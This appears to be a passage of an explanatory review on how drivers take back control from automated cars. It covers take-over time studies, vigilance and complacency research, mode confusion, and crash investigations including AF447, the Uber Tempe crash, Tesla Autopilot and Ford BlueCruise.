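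When the automation switched off at regular times, drivers kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road ahead. When it switched off because they had been looking away, their attention to the road rose sharply after 15 to 20 seconds, then declined gradually until about 40 to 45 seconds. After about the first ten seconds, steering was also steadier in the drive with regular switch-offs. The comparison can't separate the effect of preparation from that of distraction, because the regular timing let drivers prepare while the other rule switched the automation off when they were distracted.

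A driver can also steer unsteadily without losing control. In the drive with the timetable, the cars' position in the lane varied with a standard deviation of 27 centimetres over the minute, which would keep an ordinary car well inside a motorway lane most of the time. The 35 to 40 seconds matter more if the driver has to do something difficult during that time, such as drive through a narrowed lane beside a lorry.

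Some drivers take over but never steady the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which treats steadying the car as a separate phase, mentions a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers met the usual definition of taking over by pressing the brake, but then did nothing else to prevent the collision.

### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers usually respond more slowly when the car gives them more time. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds to take over began braking after an average of 2.06 seconds or steering after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65.

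The slower group was still in less danger. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres every second. A driver who acts after 2.1 seconds of a 5-second budget has 97 metres left and would have to brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop before reaching the crash. One who acts after 2.9 seconds of a 7-second budget has 137 metres left and needs only 4.1 m/s². Drivers used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to look and decide, which left 1.2 for the manoeuvre. More drivers in the slower group also steered round the crash without braking, which disrupts the traffic behind less.

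Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so. They explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how fast people can act and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and shifts into a better seating position before taking over. They therefore advise designers not to treat a short take-over time as a goal in itself.

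In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when prompted, with no hazard ahead, as they might before a motorway exit. The drivers were either monitoring the system or reading. According to Jarosch and colleagues, the median takeover time was 4.6 seconds without reading and 6.1 seconds with it, and the readers' times also varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, put the difference between takeovers with and without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the task. An engineer who allowed only the 2 seconds measured in emergency experiments would therefore rush most drivers in ordinary handbacks.

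The evidence is weaker on how much extra time improves the takeover than on how much it slows it. Gold and colleagues measured the strongest acceleration, in any direction, that each driver caused. It averaged 6.8 m/s² with the 5-second budget and 5.7 m/s² with the 7-second one, but that difference is too small to be reliable with groups of 15 and 13 drivers. Drivers who had been steering by hand all along stayed far below both (2.9 and 1.8 m/s²), although there were only 13 of them in total. Even with seven seconds, the distracted drivers clearly did worse than those who were already steering.

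*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time to take over makes takeovers worse. A more recent meta-analysis from Athens, covering a different set of 51 studies, linked shorter take-over times with harder braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. That correlation doesn't prove that haste causes crashes, because urgent situations produce both haste and crashes. Evidence on takeover quality is also limited, despite the number of experiments. All 36 simulator papers reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reported take-over times, but only eight reported crash rates.

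### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the list provides little evidence of when extra time stops helping. In one of the tests with a wider range of budgets, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. Average take-over times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds respectively, so drivers stopped using the extra time somewhere around 11 seconds.

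The review proposes setting the time budget as the predicted take-over time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. From the recommendations they list, Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer is needed because a driver who touches the controls just before the budget runs out has no time left for the manoeuvre, yet such a budget is commonly treated as sufficient. But the total of 8.65 seconds is based on averages, and a driver who takes 7 seconds to respond would have less than 2 seconds left for the manoeuvre.

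Giving drivers more time can also make takeovers worse, because a driver warned long before anything is visible may take the warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues argue that takeover performance follows an upside-down U as the available time increases. They do not specify the best amount of time, which probably differs between people and situations. In one study they cite, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

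Some cars give drivers far less time than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road-vehicle tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering and drifted out of their lanes. On average, one car alerted the driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The distracted drivers in the simulators had barely moved their eyes that soon after an alert, so only someone already watching the road could have prevented the departure.

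### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies containing 520 average take-over times from 4,556 people. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment. They also used all 520 averages to fit a statistical model that accounts for several influences at once. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover from Level 3 with a sound alert, a visual task on a fixed screen and no other traffic to consider, which takes an estimated 2.15 seconds.

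| Change | Average difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| A device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert and without a task | +1.19 s | not included |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| A demand the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | not included |
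| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
| A sound alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| A vibrating alert instead of a purely visual one (in the model, added to sound) | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |

The within-experiment figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies, so their second decimal place means little.

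The model predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device lengthens the time by 26%, having to take another road user into account by 20%, and medium rather than high urgency by 28%. Together, these raise the starting case from 2.15 seconds to about 4.2 (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.28). The same percentage adds more seconds when urgency is low. The starting case then takes 3.43 seconds, and holding a device adds about 0.9.

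Experiments on real roads show that what people are doing with their hands affects how quickly they regain control. Claus Marberger and colleagues took people on a motorway in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a hidden person. Jarosch and colleagues report that people playing Tetris on a mounted touchscreen took 3.5 seconds on average to switch off the automation, while those reading a printed magazine took 5.0. People feeling for a shape in a closed bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, and had to turn round before they could drive. Having full hands affects braking less than steering, because drivers can reach the pedal with a foot before they have put the magazine down.

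Tasks that occupy only the mind have mixed effects. In one experiment in the same review, drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. Conversation may distract drivers from the traffic, but it can also keep bored drivers awake.

The type of alert matters most for people who miss it at first. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, late detection of a purely visual alert raised the 95th percentile of response times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds, so one driver in twenty took longer than 20 seconds. A sound or vibration mostly prevents this delay, so Regulation No. 157's requirement for a combination of signals is well founded. Further refinements have achieved little so far. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard had no effect on average take-over time in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Weaver and DeLucia found that displays designed to inform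 drivers during the takeover, tested up to 2020, did not improve the takeover.

### Where the reviews disagree

Weaver and DeLucia conclude that doing other tasks makes takeovers worse, especially when those tasks need the same eyes or hands as driving. Jarosch and colleagues find practically important effects only when the task leaves drivers unable to see the signal or use their hands, and they consider looking at a well-placed screen a minor problem. Much of the difference comes from which effects each review counts. Visual tasks add little time to the takeover, as the table shows, but they do more harm to the steering that follows.

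The reviews contradict each other more directly on traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that other road users lengthen the take-over time. The Athens analysis found that take-over time falls by about 11% with each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic, and suggests that busy roads keep drivers alert. An experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues varied the traffic while keeping the obstacle the same. In the figures reproduced by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without another task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. This is better evidence than a comparison between experiments that differ in other ways, so heavy traffic probably slows a driver who has to find a gap.

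The Athens figures on urgency are harder to interpret, because urgent requests are associated with take-over times 37% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found by all three of their methods that urgency shortens them. The two analyses may have measured different kinds of urgency, such as how urgent an alert sounds and how close an obstacle is. In both analyses, drivers take longer when they have a longer time budget, but the Athens estimate is only 1.8% per extra second, or about 9% for five extra seconds.

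Age has no consistent effect. In Körber's study, older drivers regained control about as quickly as younger ones. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds, while old drivers who had been reading took 4.33. Zhang and colleagues suspect that older people compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

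### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower. But they often take over several times in an hour, which makes them faster, and they haven't spent months getting used to automation that almost never fails. For a driver who receives a transition demand every few weeks, each takeover may be more like the first one in an experiment, which took about one second longer than the next.

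*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 others in a Tesla Model S on English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked the driver either to switch on the automation or to resume control, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road.

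Some of that difference may come from the equipment. To take back control, drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a touchscreen, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a lever. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra driver training, had a safety driver beside them, and were using a Level 2 system that they had to watch.

Eriksson and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the simulator and road times, and conclude that simulators are good at showing the relative size of effects. But they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before calculating the correlation, and two sorted lists will correlate positively even if they are unrelated. The result shows that the times have a similar distribution in both settings, but it can't show that a magazine or heavy traffic slows people by the same proportion in a simulator as on a motorway.

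Company records contain much shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four vehicle manufacturers, and Google reported 0.84 seconds for 272 failures of its prototypes. The difference probably has more to do with the people in the cars than with the use of real cars instead of simulators, which is how Liang and colleagues explain it. Google used professional test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and wait for the software to fail. Marberger's passengers were also on a real road, but they had something else to do and took 3 to 5 seconds.

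Simulator quality seems to matter less than the task. Soares and colleagues associate low-fidelity simulators with shorter takeover times, but those experiments were also simpler and gave drivers no other task. Zhang and colleagues, whose model separates these influences, found no significant effect of fidelity.

### The slowest drivers

Averages are a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to run out of time. The pooled mean of 2.72 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but that measures how much the averages of different experiments vary. Estimating how many individual drivers are slow instead requires the mean and standard deviation of drivers' times within a single experiment.

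Take-over times have a skewed distribution. Nobody responds in much less than half a second, most people need a few seconds, and a few need very long. A common way to model this is the log-normal distribution, which assumes that the logarithms of the times follow the normal bell curve. If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithms have variance σ² and mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

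μ = ln m − σ²/2

The share of drivers slower than t seconds is then 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The young readers in the study by Li and colleagues had a mean time of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. A lognormal distribution with these values has σ = 0.469 and μ = 1.174. For 10 seconds, (2.303 − 1.174)/0.469 is about 2.41, and 0.8% of a normal distribution lies above 2.41, so the fitted distribution puts about 0.8% of times above 10 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for three groups from the figures that Liang and colleagues collected.

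| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | Slower than 4 s | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, reading, low urgency | 3.61 s (1.79) | 33% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Old, reading, low urgency | 4.33 s (1.84) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Young, in conversation, high urgency, medium traffic | 3.70 s (0.97) | 33% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The young readers and the young drivers in conversation have almost the same mean time to regain control, and a third of each group takes longer than 4 seconds. But the share who take longer than 7 seconds is about ten times as large among the readers, a difference that a designer who looked only at the means would miss.

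The urgent takeover times are low partly because of how the experiments were run and reported. Körber's drivers had 7 seconds before a collision, so a successful takeover could not take 9. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers excluded people who did not react at all from the reported means, which makes both the mean and the spread look smaller than they were.

The results also depend on the assumed distribution. With the young readers' mean and standard deviation, a log-normal distribution puts one driver in 125 above 10 seconds, a gamma distribution (also skewed) puts about one in 230 there, and a symmetrical normal distribution puts only one in 5,600 there. An experiment with a few dozen drivers cannot show which distribution is right that far from the mean.

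Very long takeover times may be more common than a log-normal curve predicts. On the road, the middle half of the times that Eriksson and colleagues recorded spanned only 1.16 seconds, but the longest was 15.41 seconds. A log-normal curve fitted to the median and the middle half predicts a time that long less than once in 100 million takeovers, yet it occurred among fewer than 200. In the simulator, the longest time was 25.75 seconds. These drivers could wait until they felt safe, so a long time may reflect a sensible decision to let a lorry pass first, but the car cannot easily distinguish a driver who is waiting from one who is struggling.

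If about one in a hundred attentive drivers who are reading needs more than 10 seconds to take over, a system that starts stopping the car after 10 seconds will sometimes do so when the driver was about to take control. This is mainly a nuisance if the car can reach the hard shoulder, but more serious if it stops in a live lane.

### Sleepy and impaired drivers

Very few of these experiments involved anyone who was sleepy, drunk or ill. Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness out of their model because so few studies recorded it. They say their analysis could not capture influences such as fatigue and alcohol, and they warn against using it to decide what time budget is safe. The closest they have to a figure for drowsiness is the 1.19 seconds for closed eyes, but a person with closed eyes may be wide awake. Someone who has just woken up can be slow and confused for several minutes,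 so they might grip the wheel within ten seconds and still be unfit to drive.

Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can follow either hard mental work or a long period of watching with nothing to do. A fatigued driver need not be drowsy, but prolonged fatigue can turn into drowsiness. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent, and the figures support this. But a ban on all other tasks might do more harm than good, because watching an empty motorway for an hour reliably makes drivers drowsy. A film or game on a mounted screen leaves the hands free and may keep the driver awake.

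Alcohol is harder for the car to detect than sleep. A drunk driver could pass the wakefulness checks in Regulation No. 157. She may also respond fairly promptly to the demand to take over but then misjudge the gap beside a lorry. Measuring take-over time would not show this mistake.

A longer time budget does little for people who cannot respond. Suppose that one driver in a thousand is asleep when the takeover demand begins and does not wake up. By the log-normal estimate for the young readers, about one awake driver in 20,000 would still not have acted after 20 seconds. The sleeping drivers would then outnumber the slow but awake ones by about twenty to one, so another ten seconds of warning would help almost nobody.

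## Why supervising a machine weakens the ability to take over

Even people who stay awake can become less able to take over while a machine does their work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, mainly with examples from industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator still has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually includes handling the worst situations.

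Taking over a plant requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new target level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the process swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own corrections are clumsy. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong when he takes over.

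The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time to prepare.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Companies install computers because they decide faster than people and take more into account, so the person monitoring one can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust while the crew worked on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000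 feet before he regained control. NASA slides cite the incident as an example of people failing to monitor a normally reliable system.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements. It also applies less well to cars than to industrial plants in one respect, because people who use automation on the motorway still drive by hand elsewhere. Experiments on the separate causes give a better idea of how much each matters.

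### Vigilance and complacency

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the question in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half hour, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. The decline did not appear when people had half an hour's rest between half-hour watches.

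Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's work for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Her claim is stronger than his figures support, since people still caught 72% of the signals at the end of the second hour. But the signals in his test came every two and a half minutes on average. A good driving system may go for weeks without a dangerous error, and a person who misses a quarter of such errors is not a reliable backup.

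Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to do, whereas most supervisors have other work or a phone. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported experiments in which people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. For some people the system always caught the same share of faults, either 56% or 87.5%, while for others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected far fewer of its misses than the alternating group did. Overall, they detected about a third, compared with 82% in the alternating group.

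In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the machine's misses very efficiently. They could evidently see the faults, and in the first experiment had moved their attention to the tasks that needed it. Checking a dependable machine less often is a fairly sensible way to divide attention until the machine is wrong, though researchers call it *complacency*, which sounds like a character flaw. The consistency of the machine's performance seems to have mattered more than how good it was, since the constant group included people whose system missed nearly half the faults.

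Bainbridge rejected the obvious remedy of making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She also described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Losing track of the situation

A person can watch a task continuously and still understand it less well than someone doing it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a series of navigation decisions. Some participants worked without help, some got advice from an expert system, and one group had the system make the decisions and carry them out. The study also included two levels of automation between advice and full automation. The system then failed, and all participants had to decide on their own.

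People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They still knew the basic facts but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and awareness was −0.84, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out.

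This helps explain why the drivers in takeover experiments act before they understand the traffic. To choose a gap, a driver must estimate where the lorry beside her will be in three seconds. If the car chooses the gap, she can watch the same lorry without making the estimate. But participants in the 1995 task had time to think, so its results are weak evidence of how many seconds a driver would lose.

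### Skills that fade and skills that last

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised, although Bainbridge had expected the fine timing of manual control to deteriorate. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these tasks.

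The study included only 16 pilots and didn't measure their skills before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. But it suggests that if an airline gives its pilots only more hand-flying, they will be practising the skills they have kept.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

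Doctors who had got used to the AI may have searched less carefully without it. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In the later period, examinations with the AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was also below the earlier rate without it. Unless the AI itself made detection worse, this suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. A change of habit seems more likely to me than a loss of ability, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A change of habit would also be easier to reverse.

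### Confusion about the active mode

An alert and skilled person may still act wrongly because she is mistaken about what the machine is doing. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one explanation they considered likely was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that used vertical speed. The same dial set both, so the autopilot would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of roughly 900.

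Cars now have several modes as well. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has a hands-on mode and a hands-free mode. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 recording that some test drivers misunderstood features, stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings. Jacobs gives some of their figures in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. In a trial of General Motors' Super Cruise, which Ford used for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's own studies in 2019, more than half pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct a drift out of the lane.

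Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before launch, and that neither customer feedback nor its research has since shown that drivers find the system confusing. The trials show that confusion was common among people trying such systems, and that a silent or subtle change on the dashboard is a poor way to return control to the driver. Because they involved early designs and a competitor's car, they don't show how often owners are confused today.

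### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If these causes work in the same direction, people with more automation should perform better while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, using their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

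The analysts ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most and ranked the results, giving equal ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs are in the same order, D are in opposite orders and there are no ties, then for n conditions

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance after a failure gets worse at each step. All three pairs are in opposite orders, so τ is −1. If performance drops only at the last step, one pair is tied, and the version of the formula that corrects for ties gives −0.82. The averages across experiments were:

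| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is clearer than the harm after a failure, since performance after a failure got worse in only five of the nine experiments. Tau also uses only the order of results, so it doesn't measure how large a decline was.

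The analysts found a much larger effect, −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. But this figure appears to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, both by the same research group in Berlin. The result justifies more experiments, but it is weak evidence for a design rule that the machine should display the problem and leave the choice to a person.

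In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments had other participants, such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers, and of those only the one with air traffic controllers tested performance after the automation failed. It found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

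In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in which licensed crews followed procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with differing amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

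In their reply, Wickens and colleagues point out that the automation in this experiment never failed. It was a computerised system for carrying out procedures, and the fault was in a valve in the simulated plant. Automation that still works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also question the awareness test, which asked operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a moderate effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

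*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also tested a complex control task, railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The same qualification applies here, because the disruptions affected the timetable and did not include a failure of the signalling computer.

The two sides have largely measured different events. More automation can help even experts when something goes wrong in the surroundings but the automation keeps working. In a handback, the automation itself stops or reaches its limit. The balance of the evidence on handbacks favours the lumberjack effect, but it comes mainly from novices, and nobody has a good estimate of the effect's size for professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real workplaces an open issue.

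### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and 4 minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the airspeed readings were invalid for about a minute at most. The aircraft could still fly, and the crew needed to hold a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

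The crew noticed the autopilot disconnect immediately and the pilot took the controls within seconds, so poor vigilance does not explain this accident. The crew did not understand what was happening. The BEA described the effect of surprise and found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The captain, who was on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft had already stalled.

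The aircraft's design added to the confusion. In the A330's normal control mode, the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, they had switched to a mode without this protection. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so lowering the nose, which was the correct action, seemed to cause the stall.

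The BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or the similar A340s temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings. Those crews had the same sort of automation and kept control, so heavy use of the autopilot did not make the accident inevitable. But it left this crew with little relevant practice when they had to handle a rare failure at night, and they handled it badly.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

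On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the employee was not watching the road because she was looking at her phone.

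The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the crash.

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was roughly 108 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² would stop in about 55 metres. The road was dark, and a person might not have seen her as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

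The software had been driving for only 19 minutes, well within Bainbridge's half hour, so tiredness from long watching is a poor explanation. Complacency, the word the NTSB used, fits better. The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. That left the operator as the backup for emergencies, with almost nothing to do the rest of the time.

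### Tesla's Autopilot

Several of these causes appear among ordinary owners in the crashes that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups. In 211, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the crash. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

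The 211 frontal crashes are consistent with inattention. In 109 crashes, NHTSA had enough detail to judge how long the hazard would have been visible. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. The crashes after accidental switch-offs look more like mode confusion, since a driver who believes the car is steering has no reason to correct its path. These counts don't give a rate, and they leave out the times when drivers intervened successfully.

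Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added stronger alerts through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was good enough, partly because updated cars had also crashed. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had asked the regulator to act on misuse of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the three crashes from redacted federal records. A system being on during a crash does not show that the system, or the driver's trust in it, caused the crash.

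A separate NHTSA investigation examines how well Full Self-Driving detects its own limits. According to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the agency moved the case to a more serious stage in March. The case covers nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly, and it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. Better driver monitoring could help, but a driver in thick fog may not see the hazard much sooner than the cameras do.

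### The BlueCruise crashes

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in BlueCruise's hands-free mode. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 74.7 miles an hour at night hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped car. Eight days later, in the early morning of 3 March, another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 miles an hour, in a work zone with a limit of 45. In both crashes, the data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact.

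Jacobs reports part of the explanation: to avoid needless braking, BlueCruise's speed control stops responding to stationary objects when the car is going faster than 62 miles an hour. The NTSB found that the cars' separate collision-avoidance systems were probably also unable to handle either situation. Each driver was therefore the only backup, but neither car gave its driver a reason to think so.

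In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen and relied too much on the automation. The stationary car's driver had been drinking, which may have contributed. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It also criticised Ford for letting the automation run so far above the speed limit. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 75 metres to stop from its actual speed, compared with 29 from the speed limit. The driver was unfit to drive with or without the automation, so it can't fully explain her poor driving, although she might not have picked up a phone if she had been steering.

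The NTSB completed its investigations on 31 March 2026. It recommended stronger federal standards, recording of crash data, better driver monitoring, and changes to BlueCruise to limit speeding and improve drivers' attention. The board cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation after the crashes.

Ford told the Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cited more than half a billion miles of use. Since 2021, it had reported 32 crashes to the regulator in which its automation may have been on. That would be about one crash per 16 million miles, but the NTSB found such reporting incomplete and inconsistent between manufacturers, so the rate can't be compared with that of ordinary driving. Ford's claim also depends on drivers paying attention while the system is on, which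 is in doubt.

### What driver monitoring can repair

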